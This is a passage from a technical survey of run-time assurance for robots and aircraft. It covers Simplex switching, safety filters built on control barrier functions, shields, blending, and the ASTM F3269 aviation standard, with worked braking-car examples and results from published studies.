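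#### F-16s on collision courses

In the second study, simulated F-16s fly towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The primary controller sends each one straight across, so they would all collide in the middle. The backup controller uses neural networks that are a compressed approximation of the original decision table from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. ACAS Xu is designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft.

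For the aircraft, a plan must end with all of them flying nearly level and every pair moving farther apart for several seconds. This test is sounder than the one for the robots, because aircraft flying straight at constant speed keep separating once they start. In the starting plan, every aircraft flies in clockwise circles forever.

An approach closer than 500 feet (about 150 metres) counts as a near mid-air collision. Mehmood and colleagues set the monitor's limit at 1,500 feet and compared the result with the neural networks on their own:

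| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much wider detours than necessary. Black-Box Simplex kept them closer to the straight courses that the primary controller commanded. In a test with seven aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues lowered the limit to 1,000 and then 500 feet by changing the monitor's setting, and the aircraft still avoided each other. The same change in the original system would have required recomputing the decision table and retraining the networks.

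Computing time is the main obstacle to using this in real aircraft. A laptop simulated each F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the system chooses a new command every two seconds. If the laptop simulates 15 aircraft one after another, it can cover only about seven seconds of flight before the next command is due, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. The system stays safe when the check is slow because the monitor can continue with the stored plan, but the primary controller would then have little influence. The check is much faster for the robots, whose motion is simpler. It took about two milliseconds for seven robots, even when it allowed for random disturbances.

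### Switching by real-time reachability

*Reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state the system could reach, given limits on measurement errors and disturbances, whereas a single simulation shows only one possible future. The computed set can be larger than the true one, which causes unnecessary switches. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still combines this analysis with classic Simplex switching, for controllers built with current AI models.

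In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested the combination on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, the monitor calculates a chain of boxes enclosing all the motion that would result if the primary controller's command continued for one second. If a box touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the monitor switches to the backup controller. The monitor has 25 milliseconds for each check and uses spare time to repeat the calculation with smaller, more accurate boxes. On the car's own computer, a check took about 10 milliseconds on average and almost never exceeded the limit.

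This monitor tests whether the primary controller's command would lead to a collision within one second. It does not test whether the backup controller could still recover afterwards, so the look-ahead has to be long enough to leave room for a recovery. Musau and colleagues based theirs on how long the small car took to stop. The full-size car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but a one-second look-ahead would give a warning only 20 metres from the wall. A look-ahead of four seconds, the full braking time, would give a warning at 80 metres, twice the distance needed.

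In simulation, Musau and colleagues tried three primary controllers at three speeds, with different numbers of opponents, and with and without fixed obstacles. They ran each combination five times for a minute. The collision rates they published correspond to these numbers of runs with a collision, out of 60 for each controller:

| Primary controller | Without Simplex | With Simplex |
|---|---|---|
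| Follows the centre line of the track | 34 | 0 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 | 12 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 | 10 |

Musau and colleagues write that collisions also decreased meaningfully for the second and third controllers, but the published collision rate for the gap follower increased. The increase comes entirely from the lowest speed with fewer opponents, where the number of runs with collisions rose from zero to all ten. The backup controller was an unverified, more cautious gap follower that drove at no more than 0.3 m/s. The slow car may have got in the way of opponents driving at 0.5 m/s, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. In later runs, a much longer look-ahead eliminated all collisions, but the backup controller then drove far more of the time.

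### When control returns

In the original Simplex designs, a rejected command disabled the primary controller until a person switched it back on (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019). This is reasonable for a faulty software upgrade, but a robot that loses its primary controller at the first obstacle will accomplish little.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of returning control from the backup controller. An *unlatched* monitor returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the switch no longer holds. A *latched* monitor leaves the backup controller in charge until a separate *release condition* is met. The release condition can be that a fixed time has passed, that the system has reached a certain state, or that a person has assessed the problem. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system is latched and holds its recovery manoeuvre until the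 aircraft is on a course that clears the ground.

An unlatched monitor can switch rapidly back and forth between controllers, which is called *chattering*. The car that began to brake 46 metres from the wall is 16 metres away after two seconds and has slowed to 10 m/s. It could now hold that speed for half a second and still stop one metre short of the wall, so an unlatched monitor returns control. At the next check, the car has to brake fully again. In a loop that runs many times a second, the switching can be much faster. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make the ride unpleasant for passengers.

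One remedy is *hysteresis*, a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. For example, the monitor could switch to the backup controller when $h(x)$ falls to $\varepsilon$ and return control only when $h(x)$ has risen to $2\varepsilon$. Another is a minimum *dwell time*, during which the backup controller must stay in charge. Musau and colleagues use a related rule that returns control only after the primary controller's commands have tested safe for 30 control periods, or 1.5 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues also mention blending the two controllers' commands as the system approaches the boundary, which turns the switch into a gradual correction.

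Returning control late is safe, since the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, but a badly chosen release condition can prevent control from returning at all. For the braking car, full braking holds $h$ constant, so if the monitor returns control only once $h$ has grown, the car stops 6 metres from the wall and stays there. The backup controller therefore has to prevent a violation and also bring the system to a state in which the release condition is true, in this case by reversing away from the wall.

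### SOTER

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, requires the backup controller to keep the robot within an outer, safe region and bring it into an inner, "safer" one, where the monitor returns control to the primary controller. The programmer supplies both controllers and defines both regions. The compiler checks that the parts fit together and generates the monitor's code.

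While the primary controller is in charge, the monitor regularly checks whether the robot could leave the safe region within the next two check periods, and switches to the backup controller if it could. According to Phan and colleagues, SOTER returns control to the primary controller only if the robot would stay safe for two periods whatever that controller did. After one period under the primary controller, the monitor still has a full period in which to switch to the backup again.

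For the car at 20 m/s, with checks every half second and acceleration of up to 2 m/s², both conditions give a threshold of about 69 metres from the wall, compared with 54 metres for a monitor that checks only one period ahead. Under the two-period rule alone, control is therefore taken away and returned at the same distance. To add hysteresis, the programmer has to make the inner region smaller than the largest one the rule permits, so that control returns only at 80 metres, for example.

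Desai and colleagues tested the framework on a drone patrolling a city. The primary controller, from the widely available PX4 autopilot, computed a command every 10 milliseconds, and the backup ran every 60 milliseconds. On its own, the PX4 controller flew well for most of the mission but overshot waypoints in fast manoeuvres and hit obstacles. A learned controller also followed its course most of the time but sometimes strayed dangerously far from it.

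Desai and colleagues report that SOTER kept a drone safe, both in simulation and on a real drone, even when they deliberately introduced bugs into the primary controller. They assumed that obstacles were fixed and known in advance, that there was no wind and that position estimates were accurate, so the tests did not cover sensor faults.

A later version for the Robot Operating System, a common software platform for robots, lets the programmer choose how many waypoints ahead the monitor checks. In a simulation described in *SOTER on ROS* (2020), the drone stayed further from the walls when the monitor checked more waypoints ahead. The monitor intervened earlier, and the backup controller returned the drone to the middle of the space each time.

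### Neural Simplex

SOTER returns control to the same controller that made the mistake, and the controller may repeat it. In Neural Simplex, the primary controller is a neural network, which the system retrains while the backup controller is in charge. During that time the network runs in "shadow mode", where its commands go to a simulation instead of the real system. The training algorithm heavily penalises any command that would have taken the system out of the safe set.

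Phan and colleagues offer two rules for returning control. Under the first, the monitor simulates the network for a number of steps and returns control if it would not have to switch again in that time. This rule is based on what the network is likely to do, so it can return control earlier than SOTER's rule, which covers anything the network might do. The second, simpler rule returns control once the system is far enough from the switching boundary.

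They used the simpler rule for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the monitor switches to the backup controller if the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 metres away after the next step. It returns control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover needs at least five 0.1-second steps to cover the 0.4 metres between the two thresholds, which prevents rapid switching. The backup controller brakes to a stop, turns to a random safe heading and drives on until the monitor returns control or it has to brake again.

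The monitor switched to the backup controller in 456 of 10,000 runs. In those runs, the backup was in charge for about 16 seconds on average, roughly as long as the network usually needed for a whole run. A random heading is a slow way to reach the release condition, but the delay gave the network time for almost 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a monitor or backup, from the same 1,000 starting positions before and after retraining:

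| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed a command that would have triggered a switch | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Continuing the original training for another three million samples helped less than these updates, probably because the updates concentrate on situations the rover encounters. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, which makes the improvement easier to achieve. The network still made unsafe proposals in 8 runs, so it still needs the monitor.

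How the network learns from its unsafe commands strongly affects whether it keeps proposing them. In a separate test with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks by replacing each unsafe command with a safe one, so that the networks learned only from the replacement. All of these networks proposed an unsafe command in every one of 1,000 test runs. Networks penalized for their own unsafe commands proposed none.

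The second main case study is a simulation of an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. No controller can take back an excessive dose, so the backup controller can only turn the pump off. The monitor returns control to the main controller if a simulation of the next ten time steps shows no need to switch again.

Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The monitor switched to the backup controller in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested alone, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, while the retrained network never did. But the paper reports only 61 training updates for this study, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each led to retraining.

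*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) combines Neural Simplex with a switching rule derived automatically from a barrier certificate. In simulations of a microgrid, a small local electricity network, the system stayed safe even when an attacker tampered with the neural network's inputs. The monitor left the neural network in control until shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

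### Time in charge and scope of authority

SOTER, Neural Simplex and Black-Box Simplex all have rules for switching to the backup controller and back, whereas the original Simplex design relied on a manual reset. An intermediate mode needs more than two-way switching. As in plain Simplex, the primary controller does no useful work while the backup is in charge. Running it in shadow mode improves the network but does not advance the mission. When the primary controller is in charge, its authority has no separate limit, so it can use full speed and go anywhere in the safe set as long as recovery remains possible.

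Alternating between two controllers therefore limits how much of the time the primary controller is in charge, but not what it may do during that time. In Musau and colleagues' measurements, the primary controller drove for about 80% of the time when the monitor assumed that its model of the car was exact, but only 38% when the monitor allowed for errors of 45% in the model's parameters. The monitor never gave the primary controller a lower speed limit instead of switching to the backup controller.

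A monitor that tests each command separately comes closer to graded restriction, because the range of commands it accepts narrows as the car approaches the wall. At 48 metres, it would reject a command to hold 20 m/s but accept one to brake gently at 2 m/s². But every rejected command triggers full braking, even when much gentler braking would be enough. If the primary controller keeps sending commands to hold speed, the result can be a series of jolts that average out to moderate braking.

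SOTER achieves some gradation by dividing the software into modules, each with its own primary and backup controllers. In the patrol drone, one module plans the route, another flies it and a third tracks the battery level. If the monitor switches the flight module to its backup, the backup still receives waypoints from the route planner, so the patrol can continue more cautiously. If the battery runs low, the drone abandons the patrol and lands. The switch within each module is still complete, and how much of the mission can continue depends on which module has switched.

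## Filters that correct commands without replacing the controller

A safety filter leaves the primary controller in control and sends the physical system the safe command closest to the one requested. This avoids a complete switch to the backup controller.

Engineers call the standard design *active set invariance filtering* (ASIF) because the filter intervenes to keep the safe set invariant. Hobbs and colleagues list applications in lane keeping, robot arms, walking exoskeletons and aircraft collision avoidance. Flight envelope protection applies a similar idea to a pilot's commands.

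### The optimisation problem

In each control cycle, the filter solves

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha\, h(x) \ge 0$$

- $U$ is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out, and $u$ is any candidate from that set.
- $\|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2$ is the squared distance between the candidate and the requested command. It is zero if the filter changes nothing.
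- $h(x)$ is the margin to the boundary of the safe set.
- $\dot h(x,u)$ is the rate at which the margin would change under the candidate command, according to a model of the system.
- $\alpha$ is the permitted decay rate, a positive number that the designer chooses. (Hobbs and colleagues allow any increasing function of $h$ that is zero when $h$ is zero.)

The inequality, called the *barrier condition*, limits how fast the margin may shrink. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, a margin of 400 may fall at up to 400 per second and a margin of 100 at up to 100 per second. On the boundary the margin may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition and keeps the system inside the set. Enforcing the rule only on the boundary would not work in practice, because the boundary has no thickness and leaves the filter no room to act.

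If some available command satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the safe set, $h$ is a *control barrier function*.

Many vehicles and robots have models of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ describes how the state changes without any command and $g$ describes what the command adds. The rate $\dot h$ is then a linear function of $u$, so the filter only has to find the nearest command that satisfies some linear inequalities. This is a *quadratic program*, which standard software solves quickly.

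### The braking car with a filter

For the car approaching a wall, let the command $u$ be its acceleration, with negative values for braking. The margin is $h = 2ad - v^2$ as before. The distance shrinks at a rate of $v$ and the speed changes at a rate of $u$, so

$$\dot h = -2av - 2vu = -2v(a+u)$$

Putting this into the barrier condition gives the highest acceleration that the filter allows:

$$u \le -a + \frac{\alpha h}{2v}$$

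The car needs no solver. The filter compares the request with this limit and applies the smaller of the two. At 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow the car by 5 m/s², the limits in m/s² are:

| Distance to the wall | Margin $h$ | Limit with $\alpha = 0.5$ | Limit with $\alpha = 1$ | Limit with $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 400 | 0 | +5 | +15 |
| 60 m | 200 | −2.5 | 0 | +5 |
| 50 m | 100 | −3.75 | −2.5 | 0 |
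| 40 m | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

With a decay rate of 1 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when it is 80 metres away. At 60 metres it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 50 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 40 metres at full strength. The limit tightens continuously between these points. If the primary controller brakes harder than the limit requires, the filter does not change its command.

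Suppose the primary controller keeps asking to hold its speed from 60 metres onwards. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter then slows the car as follows:

| Time | Distance | Speed | Braking applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 20 m/s | 0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 41 m | 18.2 m/s | 3.0 m/s² |
| 2 s | 24 m | 14.6 m/s | 4.1 m/s² |
| 3 s | 12 m | 10.3 m/s | 4.5 m/s² |

The margin falls from 200 to 10 in these three seconds but never reaches zero. The car finally creeps towards the wall without touching it. A Simplex monitor would have let it drive at full speed for longer and then applied the brakes fully.

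The decay rate $\alpha$ determines where the filter begins to act. If the command is to hold speed at 20 m/s, the filter first corrects it 80 metres from the wall when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 50 metres away when $\alpha$ is 2. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a choice between a gradual response that starts deep inside the safe set and an abrupt one close to the boundary.

The decay rate also has to suit the speed of the control loop. With $\alpha = 4$, the filter lets the car hold 20 m/s at 45 metres from the wall. If the next check comes half a second later, the car is 35 metres from the wall and needs 40 to stop. The barrier condition guarantees safety when the filter updates commands continuously, so a slow loop needs a lower decay rate or an extra margin.

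Hobbs and colleagues compared two filters and two Simplex designs on a simulated vehicle whose primary controller commanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. All four updated their commands ten times a second. The Simplex designs switched between full acceleration and full braking. The filters intervened gradually but kept the vehicle slightly further from the boundary because of the $\alpha$ term.

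### Margins that the command cannot change at once

The filter above relies on a formula for the safe set that already accounts for braking strength. It needs no backup controller in normal operation, but Hobbs and colleagues regard finding such a set as the method's main difficulty.

The barrier condition does not restrict the command if $h$ is instead the plain distance to the wall, $h = d$, because then $\dot h = -v$ whatever the command is. Braking affects the distance only by first changing the speed.

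*High-order* control barrier functions, which Ravaioli and colleagues include in their software framework, get around this by applying the condition repeatedly. For the car, the first step turns the distance rule into a speed limit, $v \le \alpha_1 d$. The second step limits how fast the car may approach that speed limit:

$$u \le \alpha_1\alpha_2 d - (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)v$$

This formula does not account for the strength of the brakes. If both rates are 1 per second, a car at 20 m/s may hold its speed at 40 metres, where it should already be braking fully. At 34 metres the formula requires braking of 6 m/s², which is more than the car can deliver. If both rates are 0.25 per second, the required braking never exceeds 5 m/s² at speeds up to 20 m/s, but the car must be at least 80 metres away to drive at 20 m/s, which is twice its stopping distance.

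For some systems, repeating the condition does not help. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022), in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, give the example of a drone hovering beside a vertical boundary. It has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. While it is level, neither its thrust nor its roll rate immediately affects its sideways acceleration, so the second step gives no limit either.

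### Filtering with a simulated backup manoeuvre

A variant of the filter uses an implicit safe set, so it needs no formula for the boundary. In each cycle, the filter:

1. simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state;
2. measures the margin at several points along the simulated path, and at its end the margin to the edge of the backup set;
3. calculates how far each of these points would move if the current state changed slightly;
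4. finds the command closest to the request that does not make any of these margins shrink too fast.

Let $\phi_t$ be the simulated state after $t$ seconds, $Q_t$ the matrix from step 3 and $\varphi$ the safety rule. The barrier condition for that point is

$$\nabla\varphi(\phi_t)\,Q_t\,\big[f(x)+g(x)u\big] + \alpha\,\varphi(\phi_t) \ge 0$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the current state under the candidate command. $Q_t$ converts it into a change in the simulated state, and $\nabla\varphi$ converts that into a change in the margin. Step 3 requires derivatives, so the backup controller must be smooth. Hobbs and colleagues suggest smoothing any command that would otherwise jump to its maximum.

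In the car example, simulating full braking gives a final gap of $d - v^2/2a$ to the wall. Applying the barrier condition to that gap gives the same acceleration limits as applying it to $h = 2ad - v^2$. The simulation replaces the formula and remains feasible for systems too complex for such a formula.

The backup controller has a different role here than in Simplex. Llanes and colleagues note that it may never have to take control, because the filter uses it only to confirm that the system can still reach safety.

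#### Two drones sent to the same place

Llanes and colleagues tested this variant on two 700-gram quadrotors flying in one vertical plane. The primary controller sent both drones to the same point, where they would have collided. The backup controller acted like springs and dampers, moving the drones to positions one metre apart both horizontally and vertically. The filter looked ahead one second.

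To allow for disturbances, the filter computed a box containing every state the drones might reach under the backup controller, instead of a single path. The model has eight state variables, so the box has 256 corners, and the filter combined the margins at all of them. Each additional variable doubles the number of corners, which is the main obstacle to using the method for larger groups.

The drones stopped before colliding and hovered on either side of the target point. The margin shrank throughout the published measurements but stayed positive. Under the decay rule, halving the margin cut how fast it was allowed to shrink to an eighth. A complete calculation usually took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds on a small onboard computer, including about half a millisecond for the optimisation. The control loop ran 100 times a second, which left 10 milliseconds for each cycle.

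This was a single demonstration, with positions from motion-capture cameras, and Llanes and colleagues do not give a failure rate. The formal guarantee covered only unmodelled forces that change a drone's acceleration by at most 0.0001 m/s², far less than the effect of a light breeze. The flight shows that the filter can run fast enough on a small drone, but its safety in wind remains untested.

The Robotarium uses the simpler kind of filter, with a formula for the safe set. Its operators treat each robot as if it could change velocity instantly, which makes safe sets easy to calculate. The filter then mainly has to limit how fast two robots approach each other. Hobbs and colleagues say this approach suits a public laboratory because visitors' programs run almost as written.

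### Shields for learned controllers

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. Many of these controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as "left", "right" and "stop". A filter that selects the nearest safe command is of little use with such a list. A *shield* instead removes every action that would make a later violation unavoidable, and the controller chooses from the rest.

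The car's earlier switching thresholds show how a shield tightens its restriction in steps. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its controller chooses every half second between accelerating at 2 m/s², holding speed, braking at 2 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s². At 52 metres the shield removes only acceleration. At 48 metres it also removes holding speed, but the controller can still choose gentle braking. At 44 metres only full braking remains.

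Engineers can use a shield during training as well as in operation. Hobbs and colleagues consider the best way to include one in training an open question. The pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues illustrates the difficulty, because networks that learned only from safe replacements kept proposing unsafe commands.

### Reference governors

A *reference governor* acts one step earlier, changing the goal that the primary controller receives rather than the controller's commands. For example, a driver might set the cruise control to 20 m/s, but at 60 metres from the wall the envelope for gentle braking allows only 15.5 m/s. The governor would then pass on 15.5 m/s as the target, and the cruise control would compute the commands needed to reach it.

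A reference governor resembles an intermediate mode more closely than most filters do, because an operator can understand the restriction it imposes, such as a maximum speed. But it only works if the primary controller follows its target reliably. If a neural network does not respond to the lower target, the car will continue at 20 m/s, and the governor has no control over the brakes. Hobbs and colleagues do not count reference governors as RTA, because governors act before the primary controller instead of after it. A designer with an unverified controller could use a governor to set the controller's target and still place a filter after the controller.

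### Blending two controllers

*Blending* mixes the commands of the primary and backup controllers:

$$u_{\text{act}} = (1-\sigma)\,u_{\text{des}} + \sigma\,u_{\text{b}}$$

The weight $\sigma$ depends on the state. It is 0 well inside the safe set, where the primary controller has full control, and rises to 1 near the boundary, where the backup controller has full control.

For the braking car, the weights can be derived from the filter's limits. If the primary controller commands constant speed and the backup brakes at 5 m/s², a weight of 0.5 at 50 metres gives the required 2.5 m/s². The weight is 0 at 60 metres and 1 at 40 metres. However, a weight that depends only on the state also changes commands that are already safe. If the primary controller brakes at 3 m/s² at 50 metres, blending raises this to 4 m/s², whereas the filter would leave it at 3 m/s².

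A more serious problem is that averaging two safe steering commands can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a robot is driving towards a pillar. The primary controller steers 20 degrees to the left and the backup steers 20 degrees to the right. Either command would take the robot safely past, but with equal weights the average is zero degrees, and the robot drives straight into the pillar.

Averaging is safe in the braking example because every acceleration below the limit is safe, so anything between two safe commands is safe too. Around the pillar, the safe steering angles form two separate groups with the unsafe ones in between, so the average of two safe angles can be unsafe. Jäger and colleagues describe this as commands cancelling each other out. They add that blending can create unintended resting points, where the two controllers balance and the system gets stuck. Proving that a given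 weight avoids both problems everywhere is difficult, and designers may have to bring in the backup earlier than necessary to make the proof work.

A barrier filter can still leave a robot stuck, even though it does not average the two manoeuvres. If the controller commands the robot to drive straight at the centre of a round pillar, the nearest safe command may be to drive in the same direction more slowly. The robot then stops safely in front of the pillar and needs a planner to choose which side to pass.

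### When the filter has no answer

A filter can return a command only if at least one command satisfies every condition. For a single car in front of a wall, full braking always satisfies them while the car is in the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues give a similar example of a spinning spacecraft with a limit on its rotational energy. Applying no torque leaves that energy unchanged, so the filter always has a solution.

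But a disturbance can push the system out of the safe set. At 39 metres and 20 m/s, the car's margin is −10, and with $\alpha = 1$ the formula requires braking of 5.25 m/s². The brakes can deliver only 5 m/s², so the problem is *infeasible* and the solver returns no command, although full braking is clearly the best response.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose a lorry follows the car closely. The rule about the wall might require braking of at least 3 m/s², and the rule about the lorry might permit no more than 2, so the car cannot satisfy both. Jäger and colleagues warn that filters of this type are short-sighted because they check only the current rate of change. The commands they allow now can lead to a state in which no command satisfies the conditions.

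One remedy is to compute a single safe set for all the rules together, which guarantees a solution but is harder. Another is to rank the rules, as Ravaioli and colleagues do by running several filters in sequence, with the most important last. In the example, the wall filter would run last, so the car would brake at 3 m/s² despite the lorry. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend keeping a backup controller ready in case the solver finds no answer. Llanes and colleagues' drone filter sends the backup command if the problem is infeasible.

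A corrected command that arrives late is as serious a problem as one that never arrives. A quadratic program is usually quick to solve, but the problem is much harder if the command affects the system nonlinearly. Jäger and colleagues point out that a firm limit on computing time is then difficult to guarantee. The slowest cycle matters more than the average for meeting a deadline, and their Simplex monitor needed 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, almost 150 times its average. The drones' filter usually takes 2.5 to 3 milliseconds, but this does not show that it will always meet its deadline.

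### Whether filters remove chattering or cause it

Hobbs and colleagues write that filters eliminate the chattering of Simplex systems, because the corrected command varies smoothly with the state and the request. Jäger and colleagues disagree, writing that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the barrier condition on and off repeatedly, which makes the commands jerky. They give this as a reason to choose Simplex.

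Turning the condition on and off does not by itself make the command jump, because the correction starts at zero and grows as the filter begins to act. In the car example, a request to hold speed passes unchanged down to 60 metres, and the braking then increases gradually. The claim by Hobbs and colleagues therefore holds when the model is accurate, the measurements are precise and the decay rate is moderate.

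A high decay rate changes this. With $\alpha = 20$, a car at 20 m/s may hold its speed at 41 metres but has to brake fully at 40. If the car is 40.5 metres from the wall and its distance sensor can be off by half a metre either way, the command can jump between no braking and full braking from one cycle to the next. With $\alpha = 1$, the same sensor error changes the required braking by only 0.25 m/s². The filter is also more sensitive at low speeds. At 1 m/s, a one-metre change in the measured distance shifts the limit by 5 m/s² even with $\alpha = 1$.

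The remedies for infeasible problems can also cause chattering. A filter that sends the backup command when its solver fails is working like a Simplex switch. If the problem alternates between feasible and infeasible near the boundary, the filter switches back and forth between the corrected and backup commands.

The evidence on both sides is thin. Hobbs and colleagues support their claim with theory and simple simulations. Jäger and colleagues cite an earlier paper, and their own experiments test a Simplex design, not a filter. Neither group compares the two methods on the same noisy hardware. Filters probably chatter less than a plain Simplex switch if the designer lets them respond gradually, but not if the designer sets them to act only at the last moment.

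### Continuous limits without a memory

A barrier filter passes the three tests for an intermediate mode, and a single formula both tightens and loosens its limit. For example, if the car at 60 metres slows from 20 to 15 m/s, the highest permitted acceleration rises from 0 to 7.5 m/s² with $\alpha = 1$, which in practice removes the restriction without anyone having to lift it.

But the limit depends only on the current state, so a primary controller that has sent a thousand commands to drive into the wall gets the same limit as one that has sent none. The limit prevents the collision if the model is right, but repeated corrections can be a sign that the primary controller is faulty, and the barrier condition does not account for them.

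A designer could adjust the filter during operation based on how long it has intervened and how much it has changed the commands. Hobbs and colleagues propose these measurements for comparing RTA designs. After repeated corrections, for instance, the designer could lower the decay rate from 1 to 0.5, so that a car at 20 m/s has to begin slowing at 80 metres instead of 60. The rate could return to 1 after ten minutes without a correction. Full braking satisfies the car's barrier condition at either rate, so the change would not weaken the guarantee.

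The thresholds for such a rule would have to come from testing, because the safety proof does not supply them. A simple count of corrections would also penalise a good controller in difficult surroundings. A delivery robot needs more corrections in a crowded street than in an empty one, so the rule would have to compare the number of corrections with what is normal for that place.

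## Architectures with several backup controllers

A backup controller can keep a system safe only from the states in its safe set, and one manoeuvre rarely suits every state. Suppose the car from the earlier examples is approaching a parked van instead of a wall, and the lane beside it is empty. Braking at 5 m/s² stops the car in $v^2/10$ metres. Swerving past the van takes about one second, because the car must move two metres sideways and accelerates sideways at 4 m/s².

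| Speed | Distance needed to brake | Distance needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 20 m |

Braking takes less distance than swerving at low speed and more at high speed. A car with both backups is safe wherever either one works, so its safe set is the union of the two backups' safe sets. At 20 m/s, the monitor can leave the primary controller in charge until the car is 20 metres from the van instead of 40. But if another car is in the next lane, the car cannot swerve and the limit goes back to 40 metres. The monitor must therefore determine which backups would currently work, and it needs a rule for choosing between them.

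### Backups at four levels of control

An aircraft's control system has several layers, and a fault can start in any of them. In 2015, John Schierman and colleagues at Barron Associates completed a study for the US Air Force that Nagarajan and colleagues regard as the seminal work on RTA for adaptive flight control. It covers four levels:

- *Inner-loop control* keeps the aircraft stable and holds the attitude (pitch, roll and heading) that the next level requests.
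- *Guidance* steers the aircraft along a path by requesting attitudes.
- *Flight management* carries out one aircraft's part of the mission.
- *Fleet mission planning* divides the mission among several aircraft.

A poster from the Barron Associates project shows a fleet of drones that splits up to watch three towns and then regroups. Each level of the system contains advanced software that engineers cannot certify, so each has its own monitor and backup. A level can have several backups, including "transition controllers", which bring the aircraft out of an extreme state so that an ordinary backup can take over. The transition controller and the ordinary backup work in sequence, unlike braking and swerving, which are alternatives.

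The levels depend on each other, so Schierman's team wrote an *assume-guarantee contract* for each one. A contract lists what a component may rely on and what it must deliver. The inner loop, for example, may rely on valid commands from the guidance level, and must keep the aircraft stable and follow those commands closely enough. The guidance level may rely on the inner loop, and must keep the aircraft in a safe position and on its path. The monitors check these contracts during flight. The poster leaves the contracts for flight management and mission planning open. Those levels make yes-or-no decisions, and the team had yet to work out how to analyse such logic together with the physics of the lower levels.

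The contracts also show how replacing a controller at one level can restrict the level above it. Suppose the primary inner-loop controller can bank an aircraft by up to 45 degrees, but its backup only by 20. At 30 m/s, switching to the backup increases the minimum turn radius from 92 to 252 metres. The primary guidance controller can stay active, but in an intermediate mode where it has to plan wider turns until the inner loop switches back to its primary controller.

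### The aviation standard

ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned this work into an industry standard in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), is intended for drones but may also apply to aircraft with a pilot.

The standard describes four trusted components:

- The *input manager* checks incoming data before the other trusted components use it.
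- The *safety monitor* watches the primary controller's output, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or both. If either crosses a *trigger threshold*, the monitor selects a backup.
- The *switch* passes on the output of the selected controller and no other.
- One or more *recovery functions*, or backup controllers, keep the aircraft within its limits.

The trigger threshold lies inside a set of outer limits called the *predefined bounds*. Crossing the threshold starts a recovery, but only crossing the predefined bounds counts as a failure of the RTA system. If the backup cannot bring the aircraft back inside the threshold, it can keep flying safely between the threshold and the bounds for as long as necessary. The designer has to account for the whole time from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery when choosing the distance between them.

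#### The coverage rule

The designer also has to work out where the protection applies. For each backup $i$, the set $D_{RF_i}$ contains the operating points at which engineers have shown in advance that the backup works. For each monitor $j$, the set $D_{M_j}$ contains the points at which they have shown that it detects misbehaviour. The coverage of the whole system is

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

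An operating point is covered if at least one backup and at least one monitor work there. The designer must ensure that the system operates only at covered points. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the designer can either develop another monitor or backup for a gap or forbid operation there.

ASTM points out that the covered region can consist of separate pieces. Suppose a drone has a parachute that needs at least 30 metres of height to open, an automatic landing function that works only below 10 metres, and a monitor that covers all heights up to 120 metres. The drone may fly below 10 metres and between 30 and 120 metres, but it cannot climb from the lower range to the upper one without passing through heights where neither backup works. In practice it has to stay below 10 metres until the designer finds a backup for the heights in between.

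The formula requires only that a monitor and a backup exist at each point, not that the monitor can select that backup. Nagarajan and colleagues state the condition more strictly, requiring a monitor that can detect the misbehaviour and trigger a suitable backup.

#### One selection at a time

A safety monitor can consist of several smaller monitors, each watching for a different hazard or using a different method. These may recommend different backups, so the standard requires an *arbitrator*, a component that resolves such conflicts. At any time, the safety monitor must send the switch exactly one selection, and the switch must have exactly one source. This rules out blending commands at the switch, because a blended command has two sources.

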